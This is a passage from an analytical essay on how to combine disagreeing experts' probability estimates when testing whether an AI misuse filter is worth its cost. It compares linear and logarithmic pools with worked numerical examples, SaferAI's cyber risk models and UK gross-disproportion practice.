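The experts in the study gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments added no new measures against AI risks, and about 12% if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". These efforts were deliberately left vague, and the study acknowledges that experts may have imagined different sets of policies. The experts weren't asked how well any particular measure would work, so a company can't use the difference between the two figures to estimate the effect of a filter. The study suggests a separate Delphi survey on the effectiveness of mitigations. It also suggests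 adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to test their dispute, for the disagreements that remained after three rounds.

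## Pooling before or after the risk calculation

An expert who estimates how much risk a filter removes has to combine several judgements in her head: how many people will attempt an attack each year, how often they succeed, how much harm a success does, and how much of this the filter prevents. An analyst can instead ask for each input separately and do the multiplication. With several experts, the analyst can either pool the answers on each input and run the calculation once, or run the calculation once per expert and pool the results. The same judgements can give very different results depending on the order.

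### Why the order matters

Suppose expert G puts the yearly probability of a catastrophe at 1% and thinks the filter prevents 10% of that risk, while expert H gives 0.01% and 90%.

| | Yearly risk without the filter | Effectiveness | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1% | 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| H | 0.01% | 90% | 9.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Average | 0.505% | 50% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The average of the two results is 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the analyst instead averages the inputs and then multiplies, the answer is 0.505% × 50%, or 2.5 × 10⁻³, more than four times as high. This product equals the average over all four ways of pairing a risk with an effectiveness. About 89% of it comes from pairing G's 1% with H's 90%, a combination that neither expert believes.

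If the two effectiveness figures are swapped, so that G says 90% and H says 10%, the average inputs don't change and still give 2.5 × 10⁻³. The experts' own results become 9 × 10⁻³ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, which average 4.5 × 10⁻³. Averaging the inputs first now gives too low a figure, whereas in the original case it gave one that was too high.

The general rule is

average of the products = product of the averages + covariance.

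The covariance is the average, over the experts, of the product of each expert's deviations from the mean on the two inputs. In the original case, G is 0.495 percentage points above the average risk and 40 points below the average effectiveness, and H is the reverse. The covariance is therefore −0.00495 × 0.4 = −1.98 × 10⁻³, which is the gap between the two answers. After the swap, the covariance is +1.98 × 10⁻³.

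Using whole distributions doesn't remove the problem. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) notes that the linear pool does not preserve independence. G and H may each think that the frequency of attacks is independent of the filter's effectiveness. In a linear pool of their complete views, frequency and effectiveness are related, because evidence of frequent attacks would favour G, who thinks the filter is weak. An analyst who pools each input separately and then draws the inputs independently loses this relation. Independence makes a large model easier to handle, and *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) suggests that a designer might settle for preserving it only among a model's primary events. For an expected loss, even that can be too much, since the size of the attack risk and the effectiveness of the filter would both be primary events.

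In the invented panel, the safeguard is worth its $500 million cost if pooling comes after the risk calculation, but not if it comes before. The earlier illustration split A's median into a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and an effectiveness of 10%, and C's into 1 in 500 and 50%. Suppose B's splits into 1 in 20,000 and 20%, and each expert is sure of her effectiveness figure, so that all her uncertainty is about the yearly risk. The average of the experts' mean risks is then 1.33 × 10⁻³ and the average effectiveness is 26.7%. Multiplying them gives 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, an expected benefit of $355 million a year. Calculating the benefit for each expert first and then pooling gives $654 million, as before. Pooling the inputs first understates the benefit because C gives the highest figure for both of them.

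The gap grows with the number of inputs if the same people are pessimistic about all of them. If one expert gives four inputs that are each three times another expert's, her result is 81 times as high. If the lower result is 1, the average of the two results is 41, but averaging the inputs first gives 2⁴, or 16.

### Geometric means give the same answer in either order

The geometric mean of G and H's risks is 0.1%, and the geometric mean of their effectiveness figures is 30%. Multiplying the two gives 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is also the geometric mean of G and H's results. A geometric mean averages logarithms, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of its factors' logarithms, so the analyst gets the same answer whether they add or average first.

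For the same reason, swapping the effectiveness figures doesn't change the geometric mean's result. This is a drawback for the cost test. At a loss of $1 trillion, the swap raises the experts' average expected benefit from $545 million to $4.5 billion, but the geometric mean gives $300 million in both cases.

The geometric means of the residual risk and the risk removed also don't add up to the geometric mean of the risk without the filter. G's residual risk is 9 × 10⁻³ and H's is 1 × 10⁻⁵, so the geometric mean is 3 × 10⁻⁴. The geometric mean of the risk removed is also 3 × 10⁻⁴. The two sum to 6 × 10⁻⁴, but the geometric mean of the risk without the filter is 1 × 10⁻³. An analyst who asked the experts what share of the risk gets past the filter would therefore calculate a different benefit from one who asked what share it stops.

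The agreement between the two orders holds for single numbers. With full distributions, the logarithmic pool gives an expert more influence on the inputs she is surer about, so the order can matter again.

### When to pool the inputs first

If G is an expert on attackers and H is an expert on filters, the best estimate would pair G's 1% with H's 90%, even though neither of them believes the combination. The result, 9 × 10⁻³, is higher than equal weights give, whether pooling comes before or after the risk calculation. When expertise is divided this way, the analyst should pool each input separately and weight the experts differently for each one.

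This works only if the experts have the same kind of attack in mind. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* warns that people who estimate narrow components may each imagine a different mechanism, so that the combined inputs describe no coherent scenario. G might expect many skilled groups that can get round a filter, while H expects a few lone novices who can't. Pairing G's risk with H's effectiveness would then apply an estimate made for novices to skilled attackers. Before mixing inputs, the analyst has to ask each expert what kind of attack she had in mind.

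*Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) instead combines the experts' whole causal models, and gives each model a degree of confidence that its expert is right. In one example the confidences are 0.6 and 0.7, which can add up to more than one because two experts with compatible models can both be right.

The analyst doesn't need to choose an order if experts are asked for the final figure directly, as Williams and colleagues did for the yearly probability of an epidemic. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* guessed that asking experts about the outcome of interest would do better than modelling its parts. That may be right for experts who can hold all the parts in mind. But asking directly hides which part the experts disagree about and leaves no obvious way to include test results.

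### Which inputs come from experts and which from tests

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how test results could enter the calculation. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. Its central formula is

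yearly risk = attempts × damage per success × average chance of success.

An attacker's chance of success depends on how long they keep trying. Safeguards lower that chance because the attacker has to spend some of the time looking for ways around them.

| Input | Source |
|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Experts |
| Damage per successful attempt | Experts |
| How long attackers keep trying | Experts |
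| Chance of success for a given time, without the assistant | Experts |
| The same with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using capability tests |
| How fast an attacker would send harmful requests | Experts, using capability tests |
| Time needed to get requests past the safeguards | Red-team tests |

Clymer and colleagues use the model to compare the risk with a protected assistant and the risk with no assistant at all. The risk removed by the safeguards is the difference between an unprotected and a protected assistant, and the same inputs supply it. (Their printed equation for the risk with no assistant contains the success curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

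The model takes surveyed expert judgements as an input but doesn't specify how to pool them when the experts disagree. It does combine the red-team results, where each tester has a curve showing how many requests they got past the safeguards in a given time. These curves differ partly because some testers are better at evading safeguards than others. Attackers differ in the same way, so averaging the testers' curves estimates an average across attackers. Disagreement among experts about the expected number of attempts per year doesn't reflect this kind of variation, because that number has a single correct value and at most one of the conflicting answers can be right.

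Test results can make the order matter less. If G and H both accept a red-team estimate that the filter prevents 60% of the risk, the covariance is zero, and both orders give 3.0 × 10⁻³. G and H still disagree about the attackers, and the red team can't settle that disagreement.

Time behaves differently from inputs that are simply multiplied together. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of success after 20 weeks of productive work and none before that, and evading the safeguards takes as long as the work itself. One expert thinks attackers give up after 30 weeks, and another thinks 60. If 30 is right, the safeguards leave only 15 productive weeks and cut the chance of success from 10% to zero. If 60 is right, they leave 30 productive weeks and the chance stays at 10%. The average of these results is a reduction of 5 percentage points per attempt. But an analyst who averaged the inputs would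 use 45 weeks, which leaves 22.5 productive weeks, and would conclude that the safeguards have no effect. Covariance doesn't cause this error, because the experts disagree about only one input. This is the non-linear case in which Morgan rules out combining. A linear pool of the two answers would avoid the error by keeping 30 and 60 weeks as separate possibilities.

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they handle the uncertainty by asking for conservative estimates, which err towards more risk. An analyst can't use those estimates directly in a cost test. If the estimates of attempts and damage are each double their true values, the safeguard's expected benefit will be four times too high. But an estimate of evasion time that is too low makes the safeguard look less useful than it is.

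### SaferAI's cyber risk models

The research organisation SaferAI has used the second order. In December 2025 it published nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The probability that an attempt succeeds is the product of the probabilities of success at each step of the attack.

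Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine models, which describes criminals breaking into a small company, stealing its data and locking its files for ransom. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. They gave two rounds of estimates under the IDEA protocol. The model had ten inputs and five levels of AI ability, so a complete set was 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and written reasons.

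To combine them, SaferAI's program picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws a value for every input from that expert's distributions. It therefore never pairs one expert's attackers with another's success rate. It calculates the yearly damage from those values, then repeats the process many times. The output is an equal-weight linear pool of whole-model results. For G and H, the procedure would give 5.5 × 10⁻⁴.

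Drawing from one expert at a time doesn't capture links between the quantities an individual expert is uncertain about. For example, more criminals may attempt an attack if it is more likely to succeed, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* acknowledges that the models leave this link out. Suppose one panel member's standard deviation of 0.5 comes from two equally uncertain inputs that vary independently. If the inputs rose and fell together, the standard deviation would be 0.71, and her mean would be 3.8 times her median instead of 1.94 times.

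The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities. As the assumed AI became more capable, their disagreement about quantities grew, but their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same. Because the quantities are multiplied together, an expert who gives high figures for several of them can dominate the pooled mean, as C does in the invented panel.

The pooled distribution of total risk was so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. The same is true of the invented panel's linear pool, which has a 75th percentile of 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ and a mean of 6.5 × 10⁻⁴. Disagreement between experts can produce this skew, but so can a single lognormal distribution with a standard deviation above 0.59 log10 units. SaferAI could separate the two causes by publishing each expert's result, since every draw comes from one identifiable expert.

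Part of the skew may also come from the fitted curves. For quantities, SaferAI uses a curve whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6.

If the fitted limits for the number of attackers were 10 and 10,000 and the most likely value was 100, the mean would be 1,735, and the upper limit would account for 96% of it. SaferAI also thinks damage per attack probably has a fatter tail than its method captures, and advises modelling that tail separately.

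SaferAI then checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group. For each expert, it calculated a "coherence" score, the rank correlation between the width of her ranges and the distance of her best guesses from the group's average. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. An expert with a low score was about as confident when she disagreed with the group as when she agreed. In a logarithmic pool, her narrow ranges would give her extra influence on the answers where she disagreed. Even so, the score is a poor basis for weights, because it measures agreement with colleagues, and an expert who knows something the others don't should be both far from the group and confident.

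The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI, and omit safeguards because determined attackers could bypass the existing ones. SaferAI suggests adding a factor for the probability that an attacker obtains unrestricted access. A company could then calculate the damage with and without its filter in every draw, using the same expert's inputs for both, and pool the differences. SaferAI advises against using its current figures for decisions.

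### Language models as simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented cybersecurity experts. Each had a persona, a written profile of their background and reasoning style. One human specialist reviewed the answers for implausible values.

On the ransomware model, which both kinds of panel estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply, so if two quantities were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 11. The human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were much larger than the simulated panel's, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

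The simulated experts also agreed more than the humans did, and SaferAI acknowledges that this may be because the personas are too similar. They share the same model weights and training data, so a gap in the model's knowledge affects all five. A second round of estimates didn't noticeably improve their answers. This may be because discussion helps people mainly by sharing evidence that some of them lack, and the personas all have the same evidence.

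Suppose the errors of any two personas built on the same language model have a correlation of 0.8. Then n personas carry as much information as n / (1 + 0.8(n − 1)) independent experts, so five personas and fifty personas are both worth about 1.2 experts. If an analyst added five personas to a pool of nine human experts and weighted everyone equally, the language model would get 36% of the total weight. With fifty personas, the number in an earlier study that SaferAI cites, it would get 85%. This is an extreme case of Keith's objection to counting experts, because new personas cost almost nothing. It is safer to treat all the personas built on one model as a single expert, whose weight does not grow with their number.

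Narrow ranges can distort comparisons too. In two of the simulated scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, access to current AI appeared to lower the expected damage. SaferAI attributes this partly to the model's reasoning that unreliable tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the simulated experts often giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline they had been shown. For a lognormal, halving a standard deviation of 0.5 in log10 units lowers the mean by 39% without changing the median. Likewise, a safeguard could seem to reduce risk even when the medians are equal, if the estimate of risk with it has a narrower range than the estimate without it.

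The evidence for the models' central estimates is better. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, asked panels of five personas to predict how well AI agents had done on three cybersecurity benchmarks, giving them the other agents' results. With two leading models, the predictions correlated with the actual success rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. The personas' stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Success rates lie between 0 and 100%, and the panels could compare each agent with similar ones, so these tests are weak evidence of how well models would estimate a yearly probability near one in a million.

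Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's two human studies with simulated panels. (Fritz is a co-author of SaferAI's cyber report.) The simulated and human panels agreed on most quantities, and differed most on open-ended counts and other questions where every panel was least certain. One persistent gap in the ransomware study came from an ambiguous question. Lorenz and Fritz noticed this by reading the personas' written reasons, and when they reworded the question and ran it again, the estimates became consistent. An analyst could use a simulated panel in the same way to test a questionnaire before giving it to human experts, without deciding how much weight the model's answers deserve.

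## Testing whether the safeguard is worth its cost under each pool

Once an analyst has a mean for the risk removed, the cost test needs only one division:

ratio = cost / (mean risk removed × loss).

Under gross disproportion, a company may leave a safeguard out only if the ratio of its cost to its expected benefit is higher than the disproportion factor. The panel's safeguard costs $500 million a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, so a mean of 1 in 2,000 gives a ratio of 1 and a mean of 1 in 20,000 gives a ratio of 10. The linear pool's mean is above 1 in 2,000 and the logarithmic pool's mean is below 1 in 20,000. With a factor of either 1 or 10, the company must therefore adopt the safeguard under the linear pool but may leave it out under the logarithmic pool.

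### Where the disproportion factor comes from

The worked example in HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* concerns a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The explosion has a probability of 1 in 100,000 a year, the plant will run for 25 years, and HSE values each death at £1,336,800 in 2003 prices. The expected loss from deaths is

20 × £1,336,800 × 0.00001 × 25 = £6,684,

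and the injuries bring the total to £9,283. With a factor of 10, the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. This limit is proportional to the probability of an explosion. If two experts disagreed about that probability as widely as A and C disagree about the safeguard, one would put the limit a thousand times higher than the other.

HSE calls a factor above 10 "unlikely" in this example, but that remark is about one plant and doesn't set an official maximum. The courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as "gross", and according to the UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the law doesn't define the term.

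The best-known factors come from the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. HSE's principles for cost-benefit analysis list them as rules of thumb: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. In its 2025 guidance, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested them at the inquiry. HSE's now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covered major chemical sites, gave a minimum of 1 and a "suggested" upper value of 10. Some practitioners may go higher. Slides from a 2006 meeting of pipeline operators (UKOPA) put the factor at "rarely >~30", though one line on a slide is weak evidence of what companies do.

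The test may change for the nuclear industry. In November 2025 a government taskforce recommended requiring companies to take measures that are proportionate to the risk, rather than every measure that is not grossly disproportionate to it. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, welcomes the recommendation, which closely follows a proposal from his own law firm. In March 2026 the government responded that it would define gross disproportion in legislation for the nuclear industry, hold a consultation by the summer and make the final changes before the end of the year.

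Nobody chose any of these factors with AI in mind. When deciding whether to raise the factor, HSE wants companies to consider both the risk to each individual and the severity of a major accident, and these considerations conflict in the panel's case. Suppose a catastrophe that kills 100,000 of the world's 8 billion people has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000. The average person's chance of dying in it is then about 1 in 80 million a year. The rules of thumb would suggest a factor of 2 based on individual risk alone, but the number of deaths supports a factor of 10 or more.

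The choice of pool can also affect the factor, because the factor rises with the estimated risk. An analyst who also uses the logarithmic pool to estimate the total risk may conclude that the risk is low and choose a factor of 2. The logarithmic pool's ratio of 12 would then be six times the limit instead of 1.2 times. To avoid counting the pool's effect twice, the company could base the factor on the size of the possible loss, which does not depend on the experts' probabilities.

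### The panel's results

The table gives the ratio for each expert alone and for each way of combining their distributions. The performance weights are hypothetical and apply to A, B and C in that order.

| Basis for the mean | Mean risk removed | Chance of exceeding 1 in 1,000 | Cost / expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | almost 0 | 258 |
| Performance weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.002% | 35 |
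| B alone | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003% | 26 |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.04% | 12 |
| Performance weights of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.5% | 4.5 |
| Group consensus | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 5% | 1.7 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% | 0.76 |
| C alone | 1.9 × 10⁻³ | 50% | 0.26 |

Averaging the raw quantiles gives the same ratio as the linear pool, averaging their logarithms gives the same ratio as the logarithmic pool, and taking the median expert gives B's ratio.

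With a factor of 1, the company has to adopt the safeguard only if it relies on the linear pool or on C's estimate alone. With a factor of 10, it also has to adopt the safeguard if it uses the group consensus or the performance weights that give C 5% of the weight, but the logarithmic pool falls just short of requiring it. If the company used the pipeline operators' factor of 30, it could refuse only by relying on A's estimate alone or on the performance weights that exclude C.

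The two sets of performance weights differ mainly in whether C gets 5% or nothing, and this changes the ratio from 4.5 to 35. Because of the cut-off in Cooke's classical model, C's answer to a single seed question could determine whether a company must spend $500 million a year.

HSE usually requires a company that claims a safeguard costs too much to support the claim with a sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. If the inputs are uncertain by a factor of 3, for example, and the ratio is less than 3 times the disproportion factor, HSE doesn't regard the result as compelling evidence against the safeguard, unless the company already used the extreme value. The logarithmic pool's ratio of 12 is only 20% above a disproportion factor of 10, so the company could not rely on it.

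Applied literally, the rule would go much further. C's mean is 46 times the logarithmic pool's, so the logarithmic pool's ratio would have to exceed about 460 before it counted as compelling, which is the same as testing the safeguard with C's estimate alone. HSE probably had smaller disagreements in mind when it wrote the rule, and a company could reply that C's estimate isn't a credible extreme. The company would then have to explain what is wrong with C's reasoning, which is better than arguing about formulas.

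Errors in the cost or the loss change every ratio in the table by the same factor. HSE's 2003 figure was close to $2 million per death at the exchange rate of the time. If the panel used $2 million instead of $10 million, the linear pool's ratio would be 3.8 and the logarithmic pool's would be 60, and the safeguard would then fail a plain cost test under both.

HSE's rules on what to count can also affect the result. A company may count only its own costs. For a filter, these include sales lost when the filter refuses harmless requests, but not the time a legitimate biologist loses when it refuses hers. But the company has to count every reduction in risk that the safeguard brings. If the filter also prevented smaller outbreaks with an expected loss of $50 million a year, the logarithmic pool's ratio would fall from 12 to 5.4, and the company would have to adopt the safeguard if the factor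 were 10. The linear pool's ratio would barely change, from 0.76 to 0.71.

HSE doesn't accept cost-benefit calculations like these as a reason to depart from established good practice unless the company's alternative is demonstrably at least as effective. If regulators came to treat filters of this kind as good practice, the company would need one whichever pool it used.

### Dropping each expert and finding the break-even weight

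An analyst can find out which expert the verdict depends on by repeating the test without each of them in turn.

| Experts in the pool | Ratio, linear pool | Ratio, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.76 | 12 |
| B and C | 0.51 | 2.6 |
| A and C | 0.51 | 8.1 |
| A and B | 47 | 81 |

Under the linear pool, the result depends on expert C at both factors. Without her, the ratio rises about sixtyfold and the company may refuse the safeguard. Removing A or B does not change the result.

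The logarithmic pool reduces C's influence, but its result at a factor of 10 is more fragile. If the analyst drops either A or B, the company has to adopt the safeguard. The result would also change if any one of the three experts raised her median by 71%, because that would multiply the pooled mean by the cube root of 1.71, or about 1.2. A would only have to say 1 in 580,000 instead of 1 in 1,000,000, a small change for someone whose 90% range covers a factor of 44. With a factor of 1, the company may refuse the safeguard whichever expert the analyst drops.

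The analyst can't run this check on a group consensus, because nobody can remove C's influence from a discussion that has already taken place. To run it, the analyst would need a second group, as in the Cybench pilot.

Dropping an expert is a crude test because it sets her weight to zero. The break-even weight is more informative. Suppose A and B share equally whatever weight C doesn't get. In the linear pool, C's break-even weight is

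w = (mean needed − average of A's and B's means) / (C's mean − average of A's and B's means).

With a factor of 10 the mean needed is 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, and the average of A's and B's means is 1.07 × 10⁻⁵, so

w = (5.0 × 10⁻⁵ − 1.07 × 10⁻⁵) / (1.94 × 10⁻³ − 1.07 × 10⁻⁵) = 2.0%.

In the logarithmic pool, the mean is 6.1 × 10⁻⁶ if C has no weight and 316 times as high if she has all the weight. Giving her a weight of w multiplies the lower mean by 316ʷ, and the analyst solves for the w that gives the mean needed.

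| Disproportion factor | Mean needed | Break-even weight on C, linear pool | Break-even weight on C, logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 25% | 76% |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 12% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 8% | 57% |
| 10 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2% | 36% |
| 30 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.3% | 17% |

With the linear pool and a factor of 10, a manager can refuse the safeguard only if she gives C a weight below 2%. She could refuse if she used the 1% weight that the seismic committee proposed for some outliers, which gives a ratio of 17. She could not refuse with a weight of 10%, as in the earlier example of a team that judges which models are defensible. Few people could say with confidence whether an expert deserves 1% or 3%, so in practice the manager needs a strong reason to believe that C is wrong before she refuses.

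The weights in the table also depend on C's upper tail. If C kept her median but gave a standard deviation of 1 instead of 0.5, her break-even weight in the linear pool would fall from 25% to 3.5% with a factor of 1, and from 2% to 0.3% with a factor of 10. An analyst who reports a break-even weight should therefore also report the curve it came from.

### Risk removed and residual risk

In the invented panel, the linear pool makes the safeguard look much more valuable than the logarithmic pool does, but this isn't true in general. Suppose three other experts agree that a catastrophe has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 without a safeguard, but put the chance that the safeguard fails to stop it at 0.1%, 1% and 30%.

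The arithmetic mean of their answers is 10.4%. The geometric mean of their odds (1 to 999, 1 to 99 and 3 to 7) is about 1 to 61, which is a probability of 1.6%.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the safeguard fails | 10.4% | 1.6% |
| Share of the risk removed | 90% | 98% |
| Expected benefit per year | $896 million | $984 million |
| Residual risk per year | 1 in 9,600 | 1 in 62,000 |

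Switching from one mean to the other changes the expected benefit by about 10% but the residual risk by a factor of more than six. At a price of $500 million, the safeguard is worth its cost with either mean. At $950 million, the benefit-cost ratio would be 1.06 with the arithmetic mean and 0.97 with the geometric mean of odds. The geometric mean of odds, which favoured the safeguard in the invented panel, would now count narrowly against it.

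The largest number dominates an arithmetic mean. In the invented panel, that number was a benefit of the safeguard, but here it is the safeguard's chance of failure. An analyst therefore can't call a pool "cautious" without specifying what the experts estimated.

A company may also have to keep the residual risk below a fixed limit. British regulators treat this as separate from the cost test. According to ONR, a risk can be unacceptable even when the operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and an operator may still have to do more when the risk is broadly acceptable. If the limit here were 1 in 20,000 a year, the residual risk would be twice the limit under the arithmetic mean and about a third of it under the geometric mean of odds. The company would adopt the safeguard at $500 million under both methods, but under the arithmetic mean it would also have to reduce the risk further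 or not deploy the model.

The difference in residual risk between the two pools hardly affected the decision on the first safeguard, but it can determine whether the company buys a second. Suppose the second safeguard costs $50 million a year and stops half of what gets past the first. With the arithmetic mean, its expected benefit is $52 million and the ratio of cost to benefit is 0.96. With the geometric mean of odds, the benefit is $8 million and the ratio is 6.2. An analyst should therefore report the residual risk even when the company has asked only whether the first safeguard is worth its price.

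### Choosing the rule before seeing the estimates

An analyst who sees the panel's answers before choosing a pool in effect chooses the verdict. A company that doesn't want to spend $500 million a year can use the logarithmic pool and cite that pool's record on forecasting questions, while a firm that sells filters can use the linear pool and cite the danger of ignoring a warning. Both pools have respectable defenders, so neither company would have to falsify anything, and readers couldn't tell from the result alone whether the analyst chose the pool before or after seeing the estimates.

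The remedy is to write the rule down before anyone sees an answer and to deposit it with someone outside the company. The name of the pool is not enough, because several smaller choices can also reverse the verdict. Pooling the experts' inputs before the multiplication instead of afterwards changes the linear pool's ratio from 0.76 to 1.4. Averaging quantiles on the logarithmic scale instead of the raw scale changes the ratio from 0.76 to 12. The written rule should therefore cover:

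- the exact event and the loss that goes with it;
- the pool, the weights and the scale;
- the family of curves and where the upper tail ends;
- whether pooling comes before or after the risk calculation;
- the grounds for excluding an expert;
- the disproportion factor.

The event needs a careful definition because experts may already have another one in mind. For example, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. An expert thinking of events that size will probably give a higher probability than one thinking of 100,000 deaths. If the analyst then multiplies that probability by $1 trillion, the expected benefit may be hundreds of times too high.

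Exclusions are the hardest part to settle in advance. It is reasonable to exclude people who misread the question, as in the Cybench pilot, but analysts look harder for mistakes in answers they find surprising. If C had misread the panel's question, a rule written in advance shouldn't force the analyst to keep her figure. The rule could let the analyst ask her again, provided the analyst checks A's and B's understanding in the same way and publishes the results with both the old and the new answers.

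The person who applies the rule should have no stake in the outcome, which excludes the company's staff and anyone who sells the safeguard or campaigns for it. Applying the formula takes little skill, but the same person has to judge whether an expert misread a question, and a stake could do the most harm there. Someone equally independent should choose the experts. A company that chose the panel could influence the result even if it had no say in the pool, for instance by adding a fourth expert who agreed with A.

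Setting the rule in advance also gives experts who know it an opportunity to exaggerate. Someone who wants the safeguard can overstate her estimate under a linear pool, and someone who opposes it can understate hers under a logarithmic one. The analyst can reduce this risk by telling the experts that a rule exists but withholding its details until they have answered. Cooke's scoring discourages misstatement on the seed questions, but not on the question about the safeguard, because the seed questions have already fixed the weights.

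### What to publish

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, lets a developer express a risk estimate as a score, a matrix, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. The estimate can be as brief as "moderate" or "critical", or it can pair a range of percentages with a range of damages in euros. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers lack specific guidance on making these estimates useful for decisions while still showing the uncertainty. A company could apparently meet the format requirement with a single word, without telling readers how many experts it asked or how much they disagreed.

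The Code also calls for a safety margin when developers compare a risk with the level they have defined as acceptable. The margin should allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that miss some of what the model can do, and safeguards that people get round. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers often leave this margin out.

A margin chosen for those reasons may be too small to cover the choice of pool as well. In the example with a limit of 1 in 20,000, the company could multiply the residual risk under the geometric mean of odds by 3 and still be just within the limit. But the residual risk under the arithmetic mean is 6.5 times the risk under the geometric mean of odds. A company that relies on a margin should therefore work out how much of it the choice of pool would use up.

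The most useful thing to publish is each expert's own distribution, without names if the experts prefer. For the invented panel, this means three percentiles for each expert, nine numbers in all, and the fitted curves. Anyone could then recalculate every ratio in the table of results except the one for the group consensus, and could try weights or a pool that the analyst hadn't considered. The EPA did much the same for fine particles. The experts' reasons are harder to publish when they describe ways to make a virus, but a regulator could read them in confidence, and a percentile reveals very little about method.

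The company should also report at least two pools, because a single ratio doesn't show how much the result depends on the formula. The linear and logarithmic pools with equal weights are a sensible pair because they treat an outlying expert so differently. If the company must adopt the safeguard under both, or may refuse it under both, the choice between them doesn't affect the decision. Their agreement isn't independent confirmation, though, because both pools use the same experts and repeat any error those experts share. If the pools disagree, the manager can use the break-even weight to see how much they would have to trust C to justify the safeguard.

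A company with two results could publish both and act on the one that is cheaper to follow, which would bring back the problem the advance rule was meant to solve. The written rule should therefore specify which pool's result the company will act on and use the other as a check. It should also specify what the company does when the results conflict, for instance questioning the outlying expert again or keeping the safeguard in place until someone has reviewed the case.

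Comparisons between companies will need the same discipline. Anterola and colleagues propose common thresholds for AI misuse, based on expected harm, so that outsiders can check whether different developers meet the same minimum standard. They estimate the harm that AI adds by subtracting yearly harm without AI from yearly harm with it, then multiply the result by a number that depends on the type of access. That number is 1 for a public interface, lower for restricted access, and can be higher if anyone can download the model.

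A safeguard that restricts access would lower this number, and a cost test needs an estimate of how much. But Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for cyber risk is weakest on this point. They describe their current values as illustrative and want to replace them with expert estimates gathered under the IDEA protocol, along with incident data and audited tests of safeguards. They also consider a shared measurement procedure part of any common threshold. If that procedure didn't specify which pool to use, two companies could ask the same three experts the same question and report expected benefits of $654 million and $42 million a year for the same safeguard.
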